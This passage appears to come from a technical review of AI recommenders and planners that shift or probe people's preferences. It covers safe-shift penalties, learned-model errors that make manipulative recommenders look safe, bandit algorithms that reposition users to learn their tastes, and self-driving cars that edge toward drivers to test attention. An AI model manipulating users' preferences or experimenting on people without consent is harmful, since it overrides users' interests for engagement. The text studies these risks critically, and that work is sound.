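The penalty uses the two baselines from the background section: the user's initial preferences u₀ and the preferences u_t^rnd the user would have under a random recommender. Carroll and colleagues call these "safe shifts". The random recommender approximates an ideal they cannot simulate, in which the user can see and weigh all the available content instead of only the items in a slate.

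They measure the distance from a baseline by the items the user actually chose. It is the engagement those items get from the user's current preferences minus the engagement they would get from the baseline preferences. With weights ν₁ and ν₂ on the two distances, the recommender maximises

Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t − ν₁(x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu₀) − ν₂(x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^rnd) ].

If the weights sum to less than one, collecting the terms and dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ gives an equivalent objective,

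Σ_t E[ x_tᵀu_t + ν₁′ x_tᵀu₀ + ν₂′ x_tᵀu_t^rnd ],

where ν₁′ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for ν₂′. The experiments give all three terms equal weight.

In effect, three versions of the user rate every item: the present one, the original one, and the one who would have used a random feed. In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, one user starts at 130 degrees and would drift to 80 under a random feed. If the recommender moves this user to 270 degrees and shows an item at 270, the three ratings are 1, −0.77 and −0.98, a total of −0.75. If the user stays at 130 and gets an item at 130, the ratings are 1, 1 and 0.64, a total of 2.64. The penalty depends only on the items chosen, so a shift in taste goes unpenalised if all three versions of the user would like those items equally.

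### What happened in simulation

Nobody can observe a real person's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users started with preferences near 130 degrees and tended to adopt preferences that they expected the coming feed to satisfy. This rule was adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users chose most consistently when their preferences were near 270 degrees, which made them easier to please. A recommender that planned ahead therefore had a control incentive to move them to 270. Under a random feed, most users drifted towards 80. The researchers designed the simulation this way deliberately and note that not every real service will have such an incentive.

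The networks trained on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated trajectories, each ten steps long, and the other 2,500 were used to check them. Recommenders were then trained with and without the penalty, using reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Some trained directly on the simulated users, and others only on the learned model of those users. Each score in the table is a sum over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

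| Recommender | True engagement | True rating by initial preferences | True rating by random-feed preferences | True total | Total according to the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on true users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
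| Penalty, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

With true users, the penalty raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a 30 per cent loss of engagement, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The loss is smaller relative to a short-sighted recommender without a penalty, which scored 5.71 on engagement and 9.69 in total. Part of the rise in the total is expected, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The rise shows that the training worked and that the recommender stayed close to the baselines, but whether users are better off depends on how good those baselines are.

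The last row shows the most encouraging result for the method. A recommender trained without interacting with true users achieved a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 for the one trained with them.

### An error that makes influence look safe

The third row is more worrying because the learned model estimates the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value of 3.36. It slightly underestimates the totals for both penalised recommenders. Its large errors therefore favour the recommenders that shift people's preferences most.

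Most of the learned model's error is in the rating by random-feed preferences. For the recommender in the third row, the model's estimate of this rating is 1.48, when the true value is −1.83. This accounts for 3.31 of the 3.81 points of error. The other estimates are closer, at 6.49 for engagement, when the true value is 6.40, and −0.80 for the rating by initial preferences, when the true value is −1.24. The distance from the random-feed baseline, which the penalty uses, is therefore estimated at 5.01 when it is really 8.23, so the penalty misses almost two fifths of the shift.

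Suppose a service deploys any recommender whose estimated total is at least 7. This one passes, and users' preferences start to move. Engagement almost exactly matches the forecast, so the service can't detect the error from clicks. The error is in the estimate of what users would have wanted under a feed they never saw. An error in the other direction would make the service reject a harmless recommender, which would also be a loss but wouldn't change users' preferences.

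Carroll and colleagues stress that the learned model still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones. The true totals of the two groups differ so much that even an error of 3.81 points does not change their order. But the model ranks the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order, because their true totals differ by only 0.53. Its estimates would also mislead a designer who needed to know how large a shift to expect.

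### What the method averages over

The method accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. Each forecast averages over many simulated futures, and within each future the network gives a distribution over the user's preferences instead of a single guess. Both the simulations and the distributions depend on the same learned dynamics, so running more simulations reduces sampling error but can't correct the network's errors. In the table, every standard error is below 0.1, yet one estimate is off by 3.81 points.

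The recommender has a memory, so it can learn during a session what a particular user currently wants. In the notation of the background section, it is uncertain about u but uses a single fixed model of how users change, including the sensitivity θ. It therefore has no reason to show users an item to find out how much it would change their preferences.

A designer could add that uncertainty by training several networks on the same logs from different random starting points and using this set, called an ensemble, as a rough posterior. The networks tend to agree where the logs contain plenty of data and disagree where data is scarce. When they disagree, averaging the penalty over them accounts for the chance that the influence is large.

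Suppose an unusual feed earns 1 per step. Four networks in an ensemble of five predict no penalty, and the fifth predicts a penalty of 30 per step. The average penalty is 6, so showing the feed for one step has an expected value of −5. A designer with only one of the four networks that predict no penalty would have shown the feed.

Whether the recommender goes on to test users depends on a detail of its training. The program could draw a new network from the ensemble at every simulated step. The user's response at one step would then carry no information about the next, and the recommender would learn never to show the feed. Alternatively, the program could draw one network at the start of each simulated session and keep it to the end. Early responses would then help to identify the network in use. If one showing is enough to identify it, a ten-step session that begins with the feed is worth

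−5 + 0.8 × 9 = 2.2,

because in four cases out of five the recommender can go on earning 1 for nine more steps. From eight steps upwards it learns to begin with a probe, and once deployed it will do the same to real people. This is the reasoning of the two-type model, but here it would emerge from training without anyone having programmed the recommender to experiment. The second way of drawing networks is also the more faithful one, since a real person does not get new dynamics at every step.

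Offline reinforcement learning trains agents from logs without letting them act. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) argues that when several models of the world are consistent with the logs, an agent should be trained to adapt after deployment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this adaptation as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the posterior from the logs becomes the prior for what the agent does next.

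*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. An agent has two options, and its logs cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. The predictions of the networks in its ensemble disagree about ten times as much for the second option as for the first. An agent with a large enough penalty for disagreement always picks the first. An agent that maximises its average reward over the ensemble tries the second option after deployment, then settles on whichever is better. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second option is bad, and much better when it is good. On 33 standard datasets, the paper's full algorithm was competitive with the leading cautious methods.

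If the second option is a feed that no user has seen, the same behaviour is an experiment on users. A designer can prevent it by penalising disagreement, which keeps the recommender close to what the logs cover. The recommender will then also repeat whatever influence the logged feeds had, so the penalty does not protect users if those feeds already pushed people towards true crime.

When the networks disagree about the penalty, observing a user's clicks helps distinguish between them only if they also predict different clicks. In the simulation, the largest error was in estimating preferences under a random feed, while the engagement forecast was nearly perfect. If the networks in an ensemble differed only in those estimates, showing a user the unusual feed would do little to resolve the disagreement. Giving some other users a random feed and observing how their choices develop would be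 more informative. This test causes no preference shift when measured against the random-feed baseline, but it may cause one when measured against initial preferences.

An ensemble is only a crude approximation of a posterior. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* concludes that nobody can obtain an accurate posterior over the dynamics in most applications of interest. Networks that share an architecture, training logs and an assumed choice model can also agree on wrong predictions.

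### Influence that the logs do not contain

A learned model is limited by its training examples. If a service has never exposed anyone to a certain kind of influence, its logs contain no examples of that influence's effects. To teach the model to recognise and avoid it, the service would have to expose people to it. For many beliefs and values, as opposed to tastes in videos, suitable records probably don't exist.

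Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to generalise to histories that were not in its training data. They are hopeful that it can when the logs come from many diverse recommenders, as they think the logs of real services usually would. They expect that real users, whose preferences depend on beliefs about much more than the feed, may require far more data and more varied data than the simulation did.

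The paper's data were unusually well suited to learning how a feed affects its users. In half of the trajectories, a program picked every slate at random from 72 types, each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an evenly mixed slate 80 per cent of the time and one of the 72 types otherwise. Neither rule took account of the user, so the "historical" data were the results of a randomised experiment on simulated people, with a concentrated slate at about 60 per cent of the steps. Real services mostly show people what they already seem to like, which makes the effect of the feed much harder to learn from their logs.

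Even these data contained almost no sustained pushes in one direction, though they had thousands of single pushes in every direction. If the 72 types come up independently at each step, the chance that ten concentrated slates in a row all centre within 30 degrees of the first is about one in 2.5 million. A recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to keep pushing in one direction, and the lack of such examples may be why the learned model did worst on the unpenalised recommenders.

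So the reply holds for influence that resembles something past recommenders did. But the logs needed to model strong, lasting influence come from services that have already exerted it on users. Reusing those logs is better than repeating the exposure, though it avoids new experiments only because earlier users were subjected to that influence.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) observes that modern AI systems choose content partly at random, so ordinary use continually generates "micro experiments". Standard logs record the chosen item and its probability. If a log also recorded a specific alternative and the relative probability of the two, an analyst could estimate the causal effect of a content feature without a purpose-built trial. This should help to measure the effect of one item, but estimating the effect of a hundred similar items in a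 row still requires an assumption about how the effects add up.

*Influential Bandits* (2025) tries to learn such cumulative effects from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. It treats each genre as an option and models a user's ratings as a starting level plus a matrix of effects from the genres they chose before. The analysis covers only the 73 users with at least 4,096 ratings each. It fits the model to all of a user's ratings but the last, then predicts the last one. It concludes that past choices change later ratings, but these users chose their own films. Someone who watches the best-known westerns first and the poorer ones later, for example, will give falling ratings even if their taste for westerns never changes.

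### Random feeds and real people

Nobody appears to have published a test of the penalised recommender on real users, but there is evidence on its random-feed baseline. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok that gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts in place of their personalised feed, while 6 million others kept the usual algorithm. Over a month, the random feed reduced the number of "toxic" posts people saw by 27 per cent and the time they spent on the platform by 35 per cent. The most affected users moved to other apps.

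That last finding is a problem for the baseline. The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to pick nothing. Real people can also leave, and then another company's recommender may shape their preferences. The baseline, meant to describe preferences under a random feed, would then partly describe preferences under a competitor's feed.

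Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, precisely enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points or more. Kalra explains this by suggesting that tastes are largely fixed, which would mean a low sensitivity and a small penalty for almost any feed. But everyone in the experiment had already used the personalised feed, which may have changed their attitudes in a way that lasted after it was removed.

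*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X that supports that possibility. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's curated one moved towards more conservative opinions, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The difference arose partly because people on the curated feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off.

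The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on when the baseline starts. If a designer compares keeping the curated feed with dropping it today, the penalty is close to zero because the two outcomes are similar, even though the feed had already shifted people's preferences. The penalty includes that earlier shift only if the baseline is never having had the curated feed. Estimating that baseline is the second, harder task, on which the learned networks did worse.

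Surveys could provide a check on a learned model of preference dynamics that clicks do not. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 consenting social media users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms and surveyed their political attitudes in several waves. With data like these, researchers could train a model on the logs, use it to forecast each algorithm's effect, and compare the forecasts with the survey answers.

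### Later work

Recent recommenders use learned models of users mainly to increase engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned model of how people respond to items. In a simulated session of ten turns, the recommender collected more reward than a large general-purpose language model did. The learned model assigned that reward, so the result corresponds to the last column of the table above, and there is no true total to compare it with. The paper attributes 48 per cent of the learned model's errors to chance or to circumstances the model could not observe, and describes the model as a useful proxy, "not an oracle".

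Other work has kept the concern about influence but not the learned dynamics. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) specifies in advance how a user's profile changes and includes harm in the recommender's objective. Kanwal and Tran propose a cap where the 2022 method has a penalty. At each time t they compare the average preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀,

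Δ_t = d(E_π[u_t], E_π₀[u_t]),

where d is a measure of distance. One limit applies to Δ_t at every step, to prevent rapid change, and another to its sum over time. The baseline can vary with the setting. For a teaching system it might be a human tutor, since a pupil whose preferences never changed would have learned little. They hold that a system must learn how preferences evolve, but they report no experiment.

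Their formula can understate the shift in preferences when the dynamics are uncertain, because it averages the preferences before measuring the distance. Suppose two models are equally likely, and one predicts that a feed will raise a viewer's taste for true crime by 10 points while the other predicts that it will lower it by 10. The average preference equals the baseline, so Δ_t is zero and the feed complies with any cap, although both models predict a shift of 10. Measuring the distance under each model and then averaging gives the correct figure of 10.

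## Algorithms that move users' preferences in order to learn how they move

The penalised recommender learned its model of users from logs that contained almost no examples of sustained influence. A service could fill that gap by steering what a user consumes and observing how the user's choices change. Several algorithms from research on bandit problems do this deliberately. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only for the option it chose. Most of these algorithms follow a fixed schedule, so unlike the agent in the two-type model, they run tests without first working out whether the information is worth having.

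### A user whose tastes depend on past choices

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a service with n items that shows a user a menu of k items in each round. The user's memory v records what share of their past choices went to each item. An unknown function, the preference model, turns that memory into a score between 0 and 1 for every item. The user then picks item i from the menu K with probability

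score_i(v) / Σ_{j∈K} score_j(v).

If true crime scores 0.6 and comedy 0.2, a viewer offered both will pick true crime three times out of four. Each choice enters the memory and may change the scores, so the preference model describes how this user's preferences change. The service earns a reward, such as advertising revenue, that depends on the chosen item and can change arbitrarily from round to round. It must also keep the user's choices varied by holding their entropy above a set level.

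The algorithm starts with a learning phase:

1. Pad: in every round, show the k items the user has chosen least often, until the user's history is almost even across all n items.
2. Move: take one of S target histories, each slightly different from the even one, and show the items that the user's history most lacks compared with the target.
3. Query: show a series of menus that together cover every item and all include one common item. Hold each menu long enough to count how often the user picks each item relative to the common one.
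4. Move the user back to the even history.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all S targets, then fit a preference model to the results.

For the remaining rounds, the algorithm uses the fitted model to work out which menus will produce the choices it wants.

Users in this model start with no history, so the padding governs their first choices. A real viewer who has watched true crime for years would first have to choose enough of everything else to even out their history.

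### How long the positioning takes

Let ε be the error allowed in the fitted model. With constants and logarithms dropped, padding and each move take 1/ε³ rounds and each query takes 1/ε², so the learning phase lasts

1/ε³ + S(2/ε³ + 1/ε²) rounds.

With ε = 0.1 and S = 20, padding takes 1,000 rounds. Each of the 20 targets needs a move of 1,000 rounds, a query of 100 and a return move of 1,000, which makes 42,000 rounds. Of the 43,000 rounds, 41,000 are spent positioning the user and only 2,000 measuring their preferences. The example only illustrates the proportions. The constants in the proof grow with the number of items and would make the real figures much larger.

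Positioning takes so long because every choice the user makes during a query enters their memory and changes what the algorithm is measuring. A 100-round query makes up half of a 200-round history but only 9 per cent of a 1,100-round one. To keep the disturbance near ε, the history must be about 1/ε times as long as the query.

A long history is also hard to change. By the end of the phase, a move of 1,000 rounds is about 2 per cent of the user's choices, so the targets must lie within about k/(n²S) of the even history. With 1,000 items, menus of 10 and S = 20, that distance is 0.0000005, whereas the even history gives each item a share of 0.001. By far the largest shift comes from the padding, which takes the user from whatever they would have chosen to choosing every item equally often.

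### What has to be true of the user

The method requires users who are willing to choose any item, so every item's score must stay above a minimum of k²/n, whatever the user's history. In the example the minimum is 0.1, so even the user's least favourite item must score at least a tenth of the highest possible score. A viewer who never watches horror breaks this assumption, and the algorithm could not pad that viewer's history.

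The algorithm also needs a preference model that is "locally learnable", meaning that measurements in a small region are enough to predict how the user behaves everywhere. This holds if, for example, each item's score is a polynomial of known degree in that item's share of the memory. If the score follows a straight line, measurements near a share of 0.001 fix the line, and the algorithm can extend it to a share of 0.9. The further it extends the line, the more any measurement error grows. Piecewise functions do not qualify. A viewer who is indifferent to true crime until it fills a tenth of their viewing, and then becomes hooked, would look indifferent in every query.

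The assumption lets the algorithm predict how watching a lot of true crime would affect a viewer without showing them that much of it. It takes the place of the evidence missing from the logs in the previous section. If the assumption is false, the fitted model can match all S queries and still be wrong about the effects of strong influence.

The service could test the assumption by querying histories that are far apart, but the memory makes this impractical. Suppose true crime accounts for 600 of a viewer's first 1,000 choices. The viewer must then make 5,000 other choices to bring its share down to 10 per cent. After 10,000 choices with the same share, it takes 50,000. Agarwal and Brown prove that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of widely separated histories, even if the service could dictate every choice and read the user's scores directly. For 50 histories,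 each with a different item whose share is at least 0.5 higher than in the others, their bound is 1.5⁴⁹, or about 400 million rounds.

### What the guarantee covers

Regret is the difference between the reward an algorithm collects and the reward of a benchmark strategy. After T rounds, the regret of Agarwal and Brown's algorithm is at most about T^(3/4). This bound is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds (0.1 per round) and a million for 100 million rounds (0.01 per round).

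The guarantee sets ε at about T^(−1/4), again ignoring constants, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to a horizon of 10,000 rounds, far shorter than the 43,000-round learning phase. With S = 20, the learning phase fits within the horizon only if T is above about 3 million, which would take a user making 100 choices a day about 80 years. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but it is not a practical plan for a service.

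The benchmark is the best fixed mix of items that is varied enough and that the service could get the user to choose, whatever their history. Agarwal and Brown show why they could not use a more ambitious one. In one of their examples, only item 1 earns a reward in the first half of the run and only item 2 in the second, and choosing item 1 lowers the user's liking for item 2. A user who chose only item 1 in the first half almost never picks item 2 at the start of the second. Even by the end, the service can get them to choose item 2 at most about a third of the time, compared with half if they had never chosen item 1. No algorithm can avoid large losses in such cases, even if it is given the exact preference model, because it cannot predict which item will earn a reward later and cannot undo the user's history.

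The only drawback of the learning phase that the objective counts is that the service may have earned less during those rounds. If an even history turned a viewer against true crime, no term in the objective would measure that change. The diversity requirement does not help, because a perfectly even history has the highest possible entropy. Padding also goes further than the random-feed baseline, since it favours whatever the user has chosen least.

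The design has some merit because it keeps the user's consumption fairly varied while it learns. Agarwal and Brown present their results as an argument for diversity, because it is hard to bring people back from "rabbit holes". But the algorithm fits one person's preference model, so a service with a million dissimilar users would have to shift the preferences of each of them.

### When memory fades

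In the first model, a choice made years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, instead give each choice γ times the weight of the one after it, so memory covers roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) choices, or about 100 if γ is 0.99. At that value, true crime's share of the memory falls from 60 to 10 per cent after about 180 choices of other things, no matter how long the user's history is.

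Their first algorithm for this setting skips most of the positioning. It shows arbitrary menus until a single choice moves the user's memory only slightly, then starts to optimise. Whenever the memory has drifted a set distance since the last measurement, the algorithm pauses optimisation and queries the user at their current memory. With 1,000 items and menus of 10, each measurement takes about 111 menus, each held for many rounds. The algorithm needs to know γ and requires scores to change smoothly with memory, but it doesn't need a known family of preference models. When memory is permanent, it matches the earlier T^(3/4) guarantee. The 41,000 rounds of positioning were therefore needed to fit one model for every possible history, and a service that measures as it goes can avoid most of them.

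A second algorithm intervenes much more heavily. It applies to users whose liking for an item roughly follows the item's share of their memory, and it relies on the fact that new choices can replace old ones in that memory. It first shows one fixed menu of k items for about as many rounds as the memory covers. It then shows the least-remembered items until all items have equal shares of the memory, measures the user's preferences at that point, and finally shifts the whole memory towards the mix of items with the highest reward. With 100 million rounds and a memory of 10,000 choices, the fixed menu alone lasts 10,000 rounds.

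The benchmark for this second algorithm includes almost every mix of items, because the service may be able to persuade the user to pick the most rewarding item in nearly every round. Fading memory makes the effects of a test easier to reverse, but it also lets the service move the user much further after the test. The objective does not require the service to restore the user's original memory.

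The sequel also proves an impossibility result for very short memories. If γ is below 1/2, a choice keeps less than a thousandth of its weight after ten more choices, so any shift in preferences is brief and testing the user does little lasting harm. But the memory then encodes the exact order of the last few choices, and the best menu can be different for every order, so what the algorithm learns from a test is of little use a few choices later. The number of orders grows like n^(log n), which for 100 items is over a billion if we take natural logarithms and ignore constants. For some smooth preference models, any algorithm keeps encountering orders it has not seen before, and its regret grows in proportion to T until T exceeds roughly the number of orders.

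If a short-memory user likes items more as they become familiar, the service doesn't need to learn the preference model. Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm that keeps one item on the menu for a long stretch, alongside the items the user remembers least, until the user chooses that item most of the time. The algorithm records the average reward, then tries another item. This works if rewards change rarely enough. Each trial moves the user's preferences almost as far as they can move, and the algorithm compares only the rewards the service earned.

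### Users who tire of repetition

Exposure can also make people like something less for a while. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s that follows

s_next = ρ(s + a) + noise,

where a is 1 if the service shows the item and 0 if it does not, and ρ is the fraction of satiation that carries over to the next round. The user's enjoyment is b − κs, where b is their enjoyment of the item when fresh and κ is how strongly satiation reduces it. One item in their simulations has b = 10, ρ = 0.8 and κ = 2. Leaving the noise aside, repeated showings give enjoyment of 10, 8.4 and 7.1, falling towards 2. After ten rounds without the item, enjoyment is back to about 9.1.

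The Explore-Estimate-Plan algorithm first shows each item a fixed number of times in a row. The drop in enjoyment since the first showing equals κs. Each drop is ρ times the previous one plus κρ and noise, so fitting a straight line to each drop against the previous one gives estimates of κ and ρ. The algorithm then uses these estimates to plan a few rounds at a time, letting the user's enjoyment of an item recover before showing it again.

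The learning phase takes about T^(2/3) rounds. With five items and T = 400, that is 54 rounds, or about 11 showings of each item. To learn how users get bored, the algorithm bores them by showing each item repeatedly. By the eleventh showing in a row, the user's enjoyment of the item above has fallen from 10 to 2.9.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated items. Over 30 runs, the estimation errors fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of showings, as their theory predicts. For a horizon of 30 rounds, computing the best complete plan took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 rounds ahead took under 2 seconds and gave nearly as much reward. With horizons from 60 to 400 rounds and 20 runs each, regret grew at close to the predicted rate of T^(2/3). The simulated users followed the same equations that the algorithm assumes, so these results check the mathematics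 and the program but don't show whether people behave this way.

The reward here is the user's enjoyment, so the objective counts the boredom caused while learning. But the guarantee divides the run into short windows and compares the algorithm in each window with the best plan that starts from the state the algorithm has left the user in. If earlier tests leave the user tired, the algorithm and the best plan both earn less reward, and the regret may not reflect the loss. This matters little if satiation wears off within a few rounds. The model assumes that b, ρ and κ never change, so the user always recovers and a test can't cause a permanent dislike. The service still has to wait for the recovery because it can't reset a user's satiation.

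Repetition may instead strengthen a taste. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (2026) covers both cases with one parameter, whose sign determines whether past choices raise or lower later rewards. If a test bores the user, the recommender has a reason to show something else, but if the test strengthens the user's taste, showing the same thing again brings more reward. The recommender then has a control incentive to continue the shift that the test began.

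### Learning in a separate phase or all the time

*Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) covers a more general case. The user has a hidden state with several components. Each recommendation changes that state through unknown linear dynamics, and the reward depends on how well the current recommendation fits the state. To learn the dynamics, the algorithm randomly sets each component of a recommendation to +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every probe is at full strength. Health-app trials randomise in a similar way, but with the participants' consent.

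After H rounds of this, the algorithm commits to one planned sequence for the rest of the run. It loses reward in proportion to H while learning. The error in its estimates shrinks like 1/√H, so in a run of T rounds it loses about T/√H after the learning phase. The two losses are equal when H = T^(2/3). In a run of a million rounds, the algorithm experiments for 10,000 rounds and loses about as much again through imperfect planning.

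*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret for the same model from about T^(2/3) to √T. With constants and logarithms dropped, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000 at a million rounds. Its algorithm has no separate learning phase. It plans recommendations in blocks and updates its estimates after every block. When choosing a block, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward, and the bonus is larger the less data the algorithm has on similar sequences. In simulations it collected reward faster than the two-phase algorithm, especially when past recommendations had long-lasting effects.

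The algorithm still does some positioning. It uses the first rounds of each block only to give the user a known recent history, and leaves them out of its estimates. The number of these rounds depends on how quickly earlier influence fades. For a run of a million rounds, the setting used in the proof is about 6 per block if the slowest-fading part of the state keeps 30 per cent of its value from one round to the next, and about 135 if it keeps 95 per cent. Both papers assume that all influence fades eventually, so neither guarantee applies to permanent changes.

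*PEARL* (2026) decides whom to experiment on by tracking its prediction errors for each user. It explores more with a user when a shift in preferences raises the errors, and very little when its predictions are accurate. Its regret grows with the number of users whose preferences have shifted instead of with the total number, so most people face few tests. But a prediction error is the same size whether a user's friends or the algorithm's own recommendations caused the shift, so a test that changes someone's tastes leads the algorithm to test that person more.

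### Charging for the shifts

None of these algorithms includes a separate penalty for the preference shifts it causes while learning. To work out how such a penalty would affect their guarantees, suppose a run lasts a million rounds and the first 10,000 are for learning. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 per round while the resulting shift is at full size, and falls in proportion as the shift shrinks.

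| After the learning phase, the shift | Total penalty | Growth with T, if learning takes T^(2/3) rounds |
|---|---|---|
| fades by 1 per cent per round | about 10,100 | T^(2/3) |
| shrinks only as later choices dilute it | about 56,000 | T^(2/3) · log T |
| stays | 1,000,000 | T |

The first row resembles satiation and the hidden-state models, and the second resembles the permanent memory in Agarwal and Brown's first paper. In both cases the average penalty per round still approaches zero as T grows, so the guarantees still hold, apart from a logarithmic factor that most of them omit anyway. This does little to help the user, because the number of rounds spent shifting their preferences keeps growing, and the penalty becomes negligible only relative to the length of the run.

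If the shift is permanent, the guarantee fails unless the benchmark incurs the same penalty. A designer could respond by shortening the learning phase. Suppose each round of learning causes a lasting shift that adds a penalty of 0.0005 to every later round. Over a long run, the average loss per round after H rounds of learning is about 0.0005H + 1/√H, which is lowest at H = 100, where it equals 0.15. This best value of H doesn't depend on the horizon T, whereas without the penalty a longer run would always justify more experiments.

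Adding the penalty to the reward doesn't by itself shorten a learning phase of fixed length, because the schedule doesn't depend on the reward. The penalty would affect the algorithm of Hwang and colleagues, but in a risky way. The algorithm's bonus makes it optimistic, so it values an untried block at the best plausible result, which means assuming a small penalty when the penalty is uncertain. In the true-crime example, an optimistic algorithm would use the steady viewer's penalty of 1 and show the episode that the averaged penalty ruled out.

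A designer could make the algorithm optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about penalties. It would then use the impressionable viewer's penalty of 25 and withhold the episode, but it would never learn that the viewer was steady. The proof of the √T guarantee would no longer apply, because it relies on the algorithm never underrating the best block.

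## Cars and robots that probe people to learn their state

The optimistic bandit algorithms experiment because they add a bonus to the estimated value of untried actions. Robotics researchers have used a more direct bonus, which rewards a self-driving car for reducing its uncertainty about another driver. They have also built planners that probe drivers without such a bonus.

### A reward for learning about the driver

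*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a self-driving car travelling beside a human driver who may be attentive or distracted. Attentive and distracted drivers behave much alike while the car stays in its own lane. If the car edges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not.

The car starts with a probability b for each type and updates it after each action:

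b_next(type) ∝ b(type) · P(driver's action | situation, car's action, type).

To calculate the last factor, the method assumes that drivers are exponentially less likely to take an action the lower its reward. The researchers learned a typical driver's reward from recorded drives in a simulator. It covered things like speed, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They then put less weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver.

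At each step the car's own reward is

H(b) − H(b_next) + λ · r_goal,

where H is entropy and r_goal scores the driving itself, including safety. The researchers chose the weight λ by experiment. Suppose the car starts with even odds, and that when it edges over, an attentive driver slows down with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The expected entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.60, so edging over earns 0.40 for information. If the car stays in its lane and both types are equally likely to slow down, it earns nothing for information.

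With this reward, the car edged into the next lane, braked in front of a driver behind it, and crept into an intersection, although nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as tests.

Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 then tried the system in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They watched the road on some drives and played a game on a phone on others. Each driver encountered both the probing car and one that only observed. Averaged across both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 when drivers were paying attention and 0.34 when they were playing the game. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the observing car's, whether drivers were attentive or distracted.

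The study was small, but the researchers could check the car's estimates because they had decided who was distracted. Nobody can assign a viewer a true taste for crime series, so researchers can't check an estimate of that taste in the same way. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed.

When drivers were distracted, the probing car returned to its lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection. Even so, distracted drivers face the most risk from the probe, because the car recognises that they are distracted when they fail to make room.

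### Probing without the reward

Hu and Fisac leave out the information term. Their planner keeps track of the physical state x, such as positions and speeds, and a belief b about the driver. In their overtaking example, the belief covers how distracted the driver is and which lane the driver prefers. If ℓ(x, u) is the cost of taking action u in state x, the lowest expected cost from step k onwards is

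V_k(x, b) = min_u { ℓ(x, u) + E[V_{k+1}(x_next, b_next)] }.

The car's action affects b_next because some actions draw more informative reactions than others. A better-informed planner can choose better actions later, which lowers the second term. An informative action can therefore be worthwhile even though the formula has no separate reward for certainty.

The same formula limits the probing. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, so the car won't edge over another half metre if that would add more cost than the extra knowledge is expected to save. This cost is the car's own, calculated from its beliefs.

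To continue the example, suppose edging over costs 0.3. Merging gains 4 if the driver is attentive and loses 6 if the driver is distracted. At even odds, merging straight away is worth −1. If the car edges over first and merges only when the driver slows down, the plan is worth

−0.3 + 0.45 × 4 − 0.10 × 6 = 0.9.

The probability that the driver is attentive and slows down is 0.45, and the probability that the driver is distracted and slows down is 0.10. The car therefore probes by edging over. If it is about to take an exit and doesn't need the other lane, edging over is worth −0.3, so it leaves the driver alone. A car that also got a reward of 1 per bit of information would edge over anyway, for a net gain of 0.1.

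The exact calculation is too large for most traffic situations, so Hu and Fisac use a tree of sampled futures. For the first few steps of the tree, the planner calculates how the driver's reactions will change the planner's beliefs, and after that it assumes no further learning from observation.

Hu and Fisac ran 100 simulated drives for each setting of each planner. Their planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even at its least cautious setting. A version with Sadigh and colleagues' information reward also had a low collision rate, but its driving costs were consistently higher, even after they tuned the weight on the reward. In one trial, Hu and Fisac's planner overtook the human driver in 6 seconds. A planner that did not probe stayed behind for the full 10 seconds of the simulation, although the driver was willing to make room.

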